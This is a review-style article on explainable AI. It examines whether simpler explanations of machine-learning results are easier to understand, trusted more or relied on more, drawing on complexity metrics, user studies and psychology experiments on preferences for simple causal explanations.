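# Whether researchers trust and use explanations of machine-learning results more when they take less effort to understand

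## What makes an explanation easy or hard to understand, and how is that measured?

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to many examples so that the model can make predictions about new cases. Scientists use it to classify telescope images, screen molecules and look for patterns in patient records. The models that predict best often contain far too many numbers for a person to read, so a researcher who wants to know why a model produced a result needs an explanation meant for human readers. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

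XAI methods produce explanations that differ greatly in length and difficulty. For the same prediction, one method may produce a single sentence and another a chart with fifty turning points. Guides to choosing among them often assume that concise explanations serve researchers better because researchers understand them with less effort and therefore trust and use them more. Each of these claims is empirical and could be wrong. A short explanation may still be hard to understand, and a reader who finds it easy may neither believe it nor act on it. Most experiments have recruited members of the public or professionals such as fraud analysts, and few have tested working scientists.

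### Kinds of explanation

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict whether a mushroom is edible. They used a public dataset that records 22 traits, such as odor, gill size and spore color, for about 8,100 mushrooms, along with whether each is edible. The model multiplies each trait by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the mushroom is edible. For a new specimen, it might return a probability of 4 percent. The weights and the procedure for combining them are the model, and the 4 percent is its prediction. Even this simple model takes a while to read, because the 22 traits become 120 yes-or-no inputs (odor is foul, odor is almond, and so on).

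There are several ways to explain the 4 percent. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction, such as 0.7 for odor and 0.1 each for gill size, spore color and stalk shape. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses game theory to divide the prediction among the inputs. A rule states a condition and a result, such as "if the odor is foul, the mushroom is poisonous". A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the prediction, such as "if this mushroom had smelled of almonds, it would have been classified as edible". A chart can show how the predicted probability changes with a measured quantity such as cap width. Any of these explanations can also be written as text.

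Tools used in practice combine several forms of explanation. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), fraud analysts saw a screen with a risk score, a bar chart of attributions, and short written reasons that the software derived from those attributions.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) surveys experiments with human participants and sorts the explanations in them by scope. A global explanation describes the overall logic of a model, and a local explanation describes one prediction. Ma also separates interpretable models, which people can read directly, from opaque models, which need a post-hoc explanation produced by a second procedure after training. When a short rule list is the model, its shortness doesn't make it a less accurate description. But a post-hoc explanation of a large neural network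 may be short because it leaves out much of what the network computes, which makes it less faithful, meaning that it describes the model's computation less accurately.

### Simplicity and ease, trust and reliance

An explanation can be simple in two ways. Structural simplicity is how few parts it has, such as causes, features or rules. Processing ease is how easily a reader understands it, however many parts it has. For example, an explanation that attributes a mushroom's classification almost entirely to spore color has very few parts. A mycologist will understand it at a glance, but someone who has never examined a spore will have to look up how to find its color. Researchers call the mental work of understanding an explanation cognitive effort or cognitive load.

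Studies of how readers respond to an explanation need to distinguish trust, reliance, and use. Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a result or system. Reliance is acting on the system's output, for example by throwing the mushroom away, whether or not they claim to trust the model. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. For a scientist, use means taking an explanation or finding into further work. For example, the mycologist might test for the compound behind the smell, cite the result, or adopt the same method for the next project. Experimenters often measure only one of these, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

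In the fraud study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Each review came with one of eight variants of SHAP-style attribution or with no explanation. Participants decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. No variant reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. If the researchers had measured only confidence, the explanations would have looked successful. The ratings also measured participants' confidence in their own decisions, which is close to trust in the system but not the same.

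### Scores computed from the explanation

Structural simplicity has a practical attraction, which is that a program can compute it without recruiting anyone. The most common score for feature attributions comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It starts by dropping the sign of each attribution aᵢ and dividing by the total, which gives every feature a fractional contribution pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|. The fractions add up to 1. The complexity of the explanation is the entropy of those fractions:

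complexity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread. It is 0 when one feature makes the whole contribution, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n features contribute equally. For the mushroom attribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with base-2 logarithms, the odor term is 0.7 × 0.51 ≈ 0.36 and each of the other terms is 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.33, so the entropy is about 1.36 bits. For four equal contributions, each term is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the entropy is 2 bits. Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.94 and 1.39 for the same two cases.

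Chalasani and colleagues use the Gini index, which economists know as a measure of income inequality. One sorts the fractional contributions from smallest to largest, so that p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest of n, and computes

G = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (n − k + 0.5) / n

With four features, the multipliers are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, and the largest multiplier applies to the smallest contribution. For the mushroom attribution, the sum is 0.1 × (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.375) + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.275, so G = 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. For equal contributions, the sum is 0.5 and G = 0. So a simpler explanation has a lower entropy but a higher Gini index.

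| Contributions of four features | Entropy (bits) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0 |

The two scores mostly agree, but not always. An even split between two features is simpler by entropy than one dominant feature with three small ones at 0.07 each, but more complex by the Gini index. Neither formula can determine which of the two a reader would find easier.

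Both scores are justified by claims about readers. Bhatt and colleagues reason that people cannot process much information at once, so an explanation that draws on every feature may be faithful but too difficult to understand. Chalasani and colleagues reason that customers, data scientists and regulators want the grounds for a decision in simple terms. They tested a training procedure that makes models resistant to small deliberate distortions of the input and also concentrates the attributions. On the mushroom data, it raised the average Gini index by 0.06 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percent. The experiments did not include people reading the explanations. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) states the shared premise that sparser attributions inform people better because they reduce cognitive load.

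Researchers still routinely use the entropy score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that explanations need to be easy to understand. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, presents complexity scores as measures of how easily a user can interpret an explanation. It also rescales the entropy by the number of feature groups, which makes scores easier to compare between models with different numbers of inputs. Without rescaling, the highest possible score is 2 bits for four features and 6.9 bits for the 120 mushroom inputs. On the rescaled version, where 1 means the attribution is spread perfectly evenly, the mushroom attribution scores 0.68.

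The formulas also leave out everything about the contributions except their sizes, so the score stays the same if "odor" is replaced with an unfamiliar chemical name or if a sign is reversed. A mushroom whose smell counts toward poisonous and whose gills count toward edible can get the same score as one where both traits count toward the same answer, although the reader has to weigh conflicting evidence only in the first case.

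### Measures taken from people

Researchers can also measure cognitive load by observing readers. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) lists the main options: people's own ratings, response times and errors, eye movements and pupil size, and electrical activity in the brain. A group at Harvard University and Google Brain recorded times, errors and ratings together in two linked sets of experiments on rules.

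The earlier set comes from Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 452 who passed practice questions and stayed on task. Each participant saw what was supposedly a machine learning system's reasoning about an alien's food preferences or medical treatment. The researchers used aliens so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. They wrote the reasoning by hand as a set of rules, and participants had to check whether a recommendation followed from it. The researchers chose this task because it requires nothing beyond the explanation. They set aside questions of trust, which also depend on what a person knows about the world, and warned that it may be possible to manipulate trust separately from accuracy.

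The explanations varied in three ways. The first was length, from 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the result of each rule. The second was the number of newly defined concepts, from 1 to 5. Some concepts were explicit, meaning that one line defined a name (if the alien is coughing or checking the news, it is "windy") and later rules used it. Others were implicit, so the rules repeated the full condition, "coughing or checking the news", wherever it applied. The third was how often the same input condition recurred across rules.

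Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the design with 900 recruits, of whom 367 met the criteria for analysis. They added a simulation task, in which participants predicted what the system would recommend, and a counterfactual task, in which participants judged whether changing one input would change whether a recommendation was correct. In both studies, the researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table gives the estimated change in response time, with the range across the food and medicine versions.

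| Change to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to 3.8 s | +1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more term in each result | +1.3 to 1.7 s | +1.6 to 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to 8.4 s | +5.9 to 6.0 s |
| Concepts implicit instead of explicit | −11.8 to −15.3 s | −7.9 to −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of input conditions | +2.1 to 2.4 s | +0.9 to 1.9 s |

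New concepts slowed people down most, and did so in every version of the experiment. Extra lines also slowed them down, though Lage and colleagues found a statistically clear effect of length in only one of their two domains. Each line added about three times as much time in the 2018 experiments as in the later ones, so figures like these are poor guides to how much time a reader would lose with another tool. Repetition mattered least, even though designers of rule-learning software had been working to keep their rules from overlapping. Its effect was clear in one version of the 2018 experiments and in neither version of the 2019 ones.

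Participants took between 8 and 15 seconds longer when an explanation named a concept, although both groups of researchers had expected names to help by breaking a long rule into shorter pieces. The version with names has more lines, but they are shorter, so whether it is structurally simpler depends on what one counts. The researchers suspect that participants lost time finding and connecting two relevant lines when the other version required only one. They did not test that idea, or whether naming a concept the reader already knows would have a different effect. The second gap is serious for scientists, because technical vocabulary consists largely of names for concepts they learned long ago.

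Changing the rules barely affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effects. Narayanan and colleagues found two, both in the medicine version, where accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer and rose slightly with more new concepts. They say some kinds of difficulty may make people think more slowly and carefully. Difficulty probably affected mainly how long people took, because the researchers told participants to be accurate and excluded those who failed the practice questions.

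The features that slowed participants down mostly also lowered their satisfaction. On a ten-point scale, each extra line lowered the rating in the 2018 experiments by 0.17 to 0.19 points, and each further repetition lowered it by 0.15 to 0.18. New concepts clearly lowered it only in the food version. In 2019, participants rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), and longer rules and additional concepts both raised the rating. Participants also tended to prefer implicit concepts, but that preference was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. Lage and colleagues caution that workers who finish sooner earn more per hour, so they may simply like whatever is quick. The same concern applies to much online research.

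In the 2019 experiment on length, counterfactual questions about the same rules took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, while going from 2 lines to 10 added only about 9 seconds. How easy an explanation is to understand therefore depends at least as much on the question the reader is trying to answer as on the explanation's length. None of these participants was evaluating a real scientific result, and neither project measured trust, reliance or use.

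Structure and reported effort are more closely related for charts. Kruschel and colleagues studied generalized additive models, which predict by adding up one curve per feature, so a reader can inspect each curve as a chart. They generated 1,120 charts from 20 real datasets, selected 144 and removed all labels and context. Of 83 people recruited online, 57 answered every question correctly on a short test of reading line graphs. These 57 rated the mental effort of individual charts on a nine-point scale, and each chart received at least 12 ratings.

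The researchers then compared five properties that software can extract from a curve. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning the points where the curve turns from rising to falling or back. It explained 73.2 percent of the variance in rated load on a straight-line model and 86.4 percent after a logarithmic transformation, which allows each further kink to matter less than the one before. The resulting formula is

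rated load = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

A curve with 4 kinks scores 3.9, one with 6 scores 4.4 and one with 50 scores 7.1. The 86.4 percent refers to the average rating of each chart, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between people. When individual participants had to choose the more demanding of two charts, the formula matched their choice 75.4 percent of the time, contradicted it 15.6 percent of the time and tied in the rest. The average human rating matched their choice only slightly more often, 80.3 percent of the time.

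Researchers have checked this structural score against readers' ratings, which makes it more useful, but they tested a narrow case. Participants saw one unlabeled curve at a time, while a scientist reads many together and has expectations about their shape, so a kink at a known biological threshold may be the easiest part of the chart to understand. The ratings are also self-reports of effort, which the researchers present as one facet of interpretability.

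### When the score and the reader disagree

Entropy has fared worse in a similar test. In a 2025 workshop poster, *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues took explanations from 24 language models that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation gave a weight to every word. Three annotators compared the explanations in pairs and chose which put weight on fewer words, which stressed the words they would have attended to themselves, and which was easier to make sense of. Entropy had a correlation of −0.63 with the choice of fewer words, so it does capture what people see as concise, but a correlation of only −0.22 with the choice of what was easier to make sense of.

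There were only three annotators, and they agreed closely about which explanation was more concise (correlations of 0.84 to 0.92) but only weakly about which made more sense (0.23 to 0.32). This weak agreement limits how well any score could match their judgments. It also suggests that much of what makes an explanation easy depends on the particular reader, which a formula applied to the explanation cannot measure. A low entropy score shows that the explanation concentrates on a few features, but not that a person found it easy to understand.

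The fraud study, which had more participants, including professionals, supports the same conclusion. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured concentration with an index related to the Gini index. The variant with the most concentrated attributions was one of three that participants tended to mark as confusing, with odds of a "clear" rating about a third below average. The variant they most often marked as clear ranked fifth of eight in concentration. The most concentrated variant's attributions also changed the most when the input changed slightly, so its concentration may not be what confused people. But across individual cases, after accounting for case difficulty and analyst experience, concentration had no positive association with clarity and was associated with lower confidence.

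A score like entropy may be a poor measure partly because its best value is at one extreme, a single feature, whereas readers can find an explanation too simple. Participants in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Most of the 30 scenarios landed near the middle, and some were rated slightly too simple. Combining several automatic scores does not solve the problem either, at least for counterfactuals. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports only weak agreement between such scores and human ratings, and adding scores often made prediction worse. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classes conciseness as a proxy and holds that only tests with people can establish whether an explanation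 is interpretable.

Asking readers to judge an explanation does not fully measure their understanding, because they can find it good and still misunderstand the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 participants learned to predict an artificial system's decisions from explanations that were between 55 and 100 percent correct. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the system had used. Participants' ratings correlated with how well they predicted the decisions only when the explanations were fully correct.

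## Why do people find simpler explanations more convincing?

Most psychology experiments on what makes an explanation appealing have used explanations of events, such as an illness or a broken clock, rather than of a model's predictions. Nearly all the participants were students or adults recruited online. They chose the explanation they found most satisfying, or rated how satisfying or probable each one was. These judgments resemble trust in a result, but the experiments did not measure whether people relied on or used the explanations.

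In most of these experiments, people prefer the explanation with fewer causes. The reason is harder to identify because such explanations are often also more probable and easier to read. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) discusses an earlier experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall about a woman who feels tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. People rated pregnancy a better explanation than the combination of mononucleosis, a virus and a lack of exercise. But three separate causes rarely coincide, so participants may have been judging probability alone.

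### One disease or two

Lombrozo's experiments separated an explanation's simplicity from its probability. Participants played a doctor on the planet Zorg whose patient, an alien called Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Treda could therefore have the syndrome alone or the other two diseases together.

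The first experiment had 48 students. Among those who learned nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Some said one disease was simpler or was enough to account for the symptoms, and 39 percent said one disease was more likely than two.

That last reason is sound if the diseases are equally rare. If each independently affects 1 percent of the population, the pair occurs in 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent, and the single disease is 100 times as likely. But suppose the single disease affects 1 percent of the population and each of the others affects 20 percent. The pair then occurs in 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent, which makes it four times as likely as the single disease, so someone who cared only about probability would choose the pair.

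In the second experiment, 144 students read how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In the third, 108 students saw test results for 75 aliens per disease and had to learn the frequencies from those cases. The table shows how many students chose the single disease at different odds. The second column gives the probability that the single disease is correct, assuming that it and the pair are the only possibilities.

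| Odds, single disease to pair | Probability of single disease | Chose it after reading numbers | Chose it after watching cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% | not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Participants responded to the base rates, but the single disease kept an advantage. Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices in the second experiment and found that the group behaved as if the single disease had started out about four times as likely as the pair (a prior probability, in statistical terms), with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6. The pair therefore had to be about four times as likely, as in the example with 1 and 4 percent, before the group would split evenly. When the pair was twice as likely, a fourfold advantage leaves odds of 2 to 1 for the single disease, or 67 percent, and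 67 percent of participants chose it. In the third experiment, the advantage was only about 2 to 1.

These estimates assume that people choose explanations in proportion to their probability. Someone who always picked the likelier explanation would never choose the single disease when the pair was more likely. The figure of four to one therefore summarizes the group and may not describe any one person. On a separate question, 69 percent of students correctly calculated the probability of two things occurring together, but they were not significantly more likely to choose the pair, so an inability to multiply does not fully explain the preference for a single disease.

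Participants who chose the simpler explanation also tended to remember its disease as more common than it was. In the third experiment, 6.7 percent of the aliens that participants saw had the single disease that caused both symptoms. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, participants who chose the pair estimated this figure at 8 percent on average, and those who chose the single disease estimated it at 19 percent. When the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 10 and 29 percent. The difference was statistically clear for the two conditions together, but not for the ten-times condition alone. Estimates for the other two diseases showed no such gap.

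In a fourth experiment, with 48 students, most of the preference for the single disease disappeared when participants were told how many aliens had both diseases. The pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, at about 73 aliens against 50. Only 17 percent of the participants given these numbers chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent at the same odds in the second experiment. Among those asked for the "most likely" explanation but not told how many aliens had both diseases, 46 percent still chose the single disease. Lombrozo concluded that people rely on simplicity when they lack clear information about probability.

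Lombrozo describes an earlier study by David Lagnado, whose participants were the most like working scientists. Lagnado gave 20 computer science graduate students several versions of a similar problem and told them the probability of having both diseases. None preferred the simpler explanation when it was less probable.

### Unexplained causes

Counting unexplained causes turned out to be a better measure of simplicity than counting all causes. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, illustrate this with a man, Billy, who is tired and losing weight. Insomnia could explain the tiredness and a poor appetite the weight loss, which leaves two unexplained causes. If depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite, the explanation has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained.

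Pacer and Lombrozo invented alien diseases with the same structure. In their first experiment, 36 people chose between a fuller explanation and a shorter one. When the extra disease explained two others, 83 percent chose the fuller explanation. When it explained only one other disease, so that each option had one unexplained cause, 44 percent did, close to an even split. If people had been counting all causes, they would have preferred the shorter explanation both times.

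The preference persisted when 291 people first saw how often the diseases occurred together. They favored the explanation with fewer unexplained causes as if it had started out about twice as likely as the alternative. In another experiment, 168 people chose an explanation either before or after estimating the frequencies. When the evidence did not favor the simpler explanation, people who chose it overstated the evidence for it more if they chose before estimating. Choosing an explanation therefore seems to contribute to distorted memory, not just result from it.

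Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value an underlying cause because it helps them predict and change its effects. In line with this, the 117 people in the last experiment chose the underlying disease more often when it was more strongly linked to its effects. About half of the people recruited for the four experiments failed comprehension checks, so the results describe fairly careful readers. Even among these readers, no more than 11 percent in any experiment gave simplicity as their reason.

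Adding a part can therefore make an explanation more convincing if the new part accounts for several others. The entropy and Gini scores cannot measure this effect because they leave out how features affect one another.

### Simplicity as a cue to probability

One account of the preference is that people use simplicity to estimate probability when they cannot calculate it. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, set this out using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. For two explanations it reads

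odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × how much better the first explanation predicts the evidence

In their example, a plane has crashed, and either the landing system failed or the wings and the engine both failed. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the single failure starts out 1,000 times as likely as the double one. But witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine. If the double failure would certainly produce both the smoke and the crash, and the landing failure would do so only once in 10,000 cases, the odds of the single failure against the double one become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, which makes the more complex explanation ten times as likely.

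Johnson and colleagues propose that people handle this trade-off with two opposing rules of thumb. They take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. The first study found both tendencies. In later studies, people preferred simple explanations more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when they only sometimes did, and more strongly for physical events than for social ones.

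In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) tested whether these estimates fully explain the preference. They asked 233 adults about alien diseases without giving them any base rates. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the starting probability of the single disease at 33 on average and that of the pair at 23. They also rated the single disease as more likely to produce the symptoms (81 against 66), the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues had found. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results in a supplementary study and traced the difference partly to differences in wording, which implied different things about whether the symptoms occur independently.

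The two estimates did not fully explain the preference. After adjusting for both, the single disease still had an advantage of about 28 points in ratings of both probability and satisfaction. When another 233 people were given numerical values for both quantities, the advantage fell to 13 points for probability but only to 24 for satisfaction. People do seem to use simplicity in place of a difficult calculation, since they rely on it less when part of the calculation has been done for them, but that cannot explain why they still find the simpler explanation almost as satisfying.

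### Causes that people ignore

Some of the remaining bias may come from a mistake in reasoning. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2024) propose that people consider the causes an explanation includes but ignore the ones it rules out. They tested this in three studies with 982 participants in total.

In one problem, participants had to explain why an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both faults, worn gears cause only the slow running, and a winding malfunction causes only the skipping. Participants compared two explanations. In the first, only the spring-plugs were at fault. In the second, the gears and winding were at fault but the spring-plugs were not. If each cause is independently present in 80 percent of clocks, the first explanation has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2 percent and the second 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8 percent,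 so the second is four times as likely. Someone who ignores the absent causes compares 80 percent with 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and wrongly favors the single cause.

When each problem occurs in 20 percent of clocks, the correct odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the single cause. Participants' judgments should therefore have reversed between rare and common problems. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favor the single cause, the average judgment was 1.84 for rare problems and still 1.13 for common ones. Of the participants who saw both cases, 43 percent favored the single cause every time and 14 percent correctly reversed their judgments.

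The other two studies made absent causes harder to overlook. In one, the presence of another cause would have changed the outcome, and the share of participants who reversed correctly rose from 16 to 34 percent. In the other, the researchers described an absent cause as a state with effects of its own, such as a machine being in low-power mode rather than off. Both changes reduced the bias, which is good evidence that people do make this mistake.

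Ignoring absent diseases can't account for all of Lombrozo's earlier results, though. In one condition, participants who made this mistake would still have found the pair of diseases ten times as likely as the single disease. Counting absent diseases would have raised the odds to nearly 300 to 1, because most aliens had at least one of the two common diseases. Yet 39 percent of participants chose the single disease.

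### Efficiency and effort

Another proposal is that people like simple explanations for the same reason they like efficient ways of doing things. Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and colleagues ran seven experiments with about 2,800 people, according to the University of Waterloo press release *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*. Participants favored simpler explanations and also judged simpler methods to be faster and more effective, according to Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*.

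In one of the scenarios, described on the website Homiletix, gray flies turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion, which produces the other two substances inside them. Calion plays the same role as depression does in Billy's case, so the preference for it agrees with Pacer and Lombrozo. But other things being equal, a fly is more likely to come across one food than two, and a method with one step has fewer chances to go wrong. The two preferences could therefore be similar because both follow probability, rather than because people have a general liking for efficiency.

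*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* found that people used simplicity more when they aimed for accuracy than when they aimed for efficiency. In two studies, 766 participants with one of these goals compared a one-cause explanation with a two-cause one. Those aiming for accuracy generally used simplicity in combination with information about probability. Using simplicity was associated with slower and more accurate judgments. These results are evidence against the idea that people use simplicity to save effort, which predicts that they would use it more when they want to finish quickly.

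This result counts against the idea that people use simplicity mainly as a shortcut. The link with accuracy is weaker evidence that simplicity helps, because people who take their time may do better for other reasons. The result also doesn't show whether some of the explanations are easier to understand than others. Someone can work hard on a decision and still prefer the option that is easier to follow.

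### Ease of processing

Two explanations can name the same cause but differ in how much effort they take to understand. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) compares "the short circuit caused the fire" with "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire". Both may refer to the same short circuit, but a listener has to work out which event the second one means. A fair test of processing ease varies the wording in this way while keeping the cause the same.

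The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports such a test, and its results are the most important for choosing between these accounts. Participants sometimes judged the simpler explanation more probable than the evidence warranted. This bias disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, and also after participants had seen several similar problems. The number of causes was the same throughout, so if the number itself had caused the bias, neither change should have removed it.

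The preprint also contradicts the idea that people consider simple explanations more likely before seeing any evidence. When its participants estimated each explanation's likelihood beforehand, errors in arithmetic led them to favor the complex one. Lombrozo had inferred this belief in simplicity from people's choices, without asking for estimates. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo did ask in 2022 and got higher estimates for the simple explanation, but their participants had no base rates. The results may therefore differ because participants had different information, and the disagreement weakens the case that the original fourfold figure describes what people believe.

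Processing ease could also explain the results of the older experiments. When Lombrozo added that about 73 aliens had both diseases, she gave participants a probability, but she also let them treat the pair as a single item and compare it directly with the 50 aliens who had the other disease. Lagnado's graduate students, who had both the joint probability and repeated practice, showed no bias.

This account has two difficulties. First, clearer wording and practice may make an explanation easier to read, but they may also make its probability easier to work out, and these are different kinds of ease. A designer could make an explanation easier to read by rewriting a sentence, but might need to give the reader a number to make its probability easier to work out. Second, Pacer and Lombrozo's participants preferred an explanation with three diseases to one with two. If ease explains that choice,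 a chain of events with one starting point must be easier to follow than two separate illnesses that happen to occur together. This is plausible, but it means that length is not a reliable measure of how easy an explanation is to process.

Calling an explanation simple can also make people favor it. *The Allure of Simplicity*, with 1,312 participants, found that the label "simplest" could shift people's choices beyond what the probabilities justified, while "most complex" and "most unifying" had no such consistent effect. The "simplest" label had less influence when the explanations were more familiar and less mathematical. Many machine-learning results are unfamiliar and mathematical, though researchers' training, which these experiments did not test, may protect them from the label's influence.

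A good part of the preference for simpler explanations comes from judgments about probability, since people follow base rates and rely less on simplicity when they have clear numbers. But people also prefer simpler explanations more than the evidence supports. The most promising explanation for this extra preference is that simpler explanations are easier to process, because changing only the wording removed it.

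### When people prefer more complex explanations

Outside these puzzles, people can prefer the more complex explanation. Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) reports a study by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues, who took explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for accessible answers, and from other websites. Explanations that people rated as more complex also got higher quality ratings (r = .49, p = .03), although the researchers had expected the opposite. These figures imply a sample of only about 20 explanations, so the estimate is rough.

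*Explainable agency* (2024), a study of how people respond to explanations from artificial agents, reports that the length of Zemla's explanations and the number of causal mechanisms in them also predicted their quality, so the result did not depend only on what people meant by "complex". The proposed reason is that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

The tasks differ in a way that could produce both results. Either explanation of Treda's illness accounts completely for the symptoms, so a second disease adds nothing the reader needs. An answer on a website may leave gaps that a further cause or step can fill. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, complexity improves the fit to the evidence for the website answers but not for Treda's illness. Liquin and Lombrozo (2019), in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*,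 likewise found, with 544 adults, that the preference for simplicity depends on how causes connect to effects and on what people know about probabilities.

A later study by Zemla and colleagues (2023), which Vrantsidis and Lombrozo review, comes closer to testing this directly. It used competing explanations like those in the alien problems, and people favored the simpler one less when they were told how the causes worked. A longer explanation may be easier to follow when it supplies a step the reader would otherwise have to guess.

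The studies also used different materials. Zemla's 2017 participants rated real answers to different questions, and someone who knows a subject well may write an answer that is both longer and better. The complexity of the events may matter too. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) argue in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. Two symptoms in an invented alien are a simple event, but people often go online to ask about more complex ones.

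*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* cautions against applying findings about alien diseases to real life, where people can draw on what they already know. This caution applies even more to scientists, who usually know a good deal about the causes in their own field and may notice when a short explanation leaves one out.

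## Do people trust a model more when its explanation is simpler?

People's preference for simple explanations of an illness or a broken clock may not carry over to explanations of a model, because someone reading a model's explanation also has to judge the prediction and often has to act on it. Few researchers have tested whether people trust such an explanation more when it takes less effort to understand. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, searched five research databases and found only 17 relevant publications on explanations and cognitive load. Twelve were theoretical, and the other five mostly compared one kind of explanation with no explanation.

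Research on trust in AI also relies heavily on what participants say about their own trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how design affects trust. Of these, 24 used only participants' own ratings, two measured only behavior, and seven combined ratings with another measure.

### Fewer features in the model

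Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether people rely more on a simpler model (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features.

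One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights (each bathroom added $350,000, for example), while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and all versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

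The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The rest practiced on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, rated their confidence that it was right and gave their own price estimate. A smaller gap between their own estimate and the model's prediction indicates greater reliance on the model.

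Participants who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. The researchers chose a sample large enough for at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one. Relying more on the model would have improved participants' estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

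Participants rated their confidence in the two-feature model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, although they followed it no more closely. A second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels, replicated the other two results but not this small difference in confidence.

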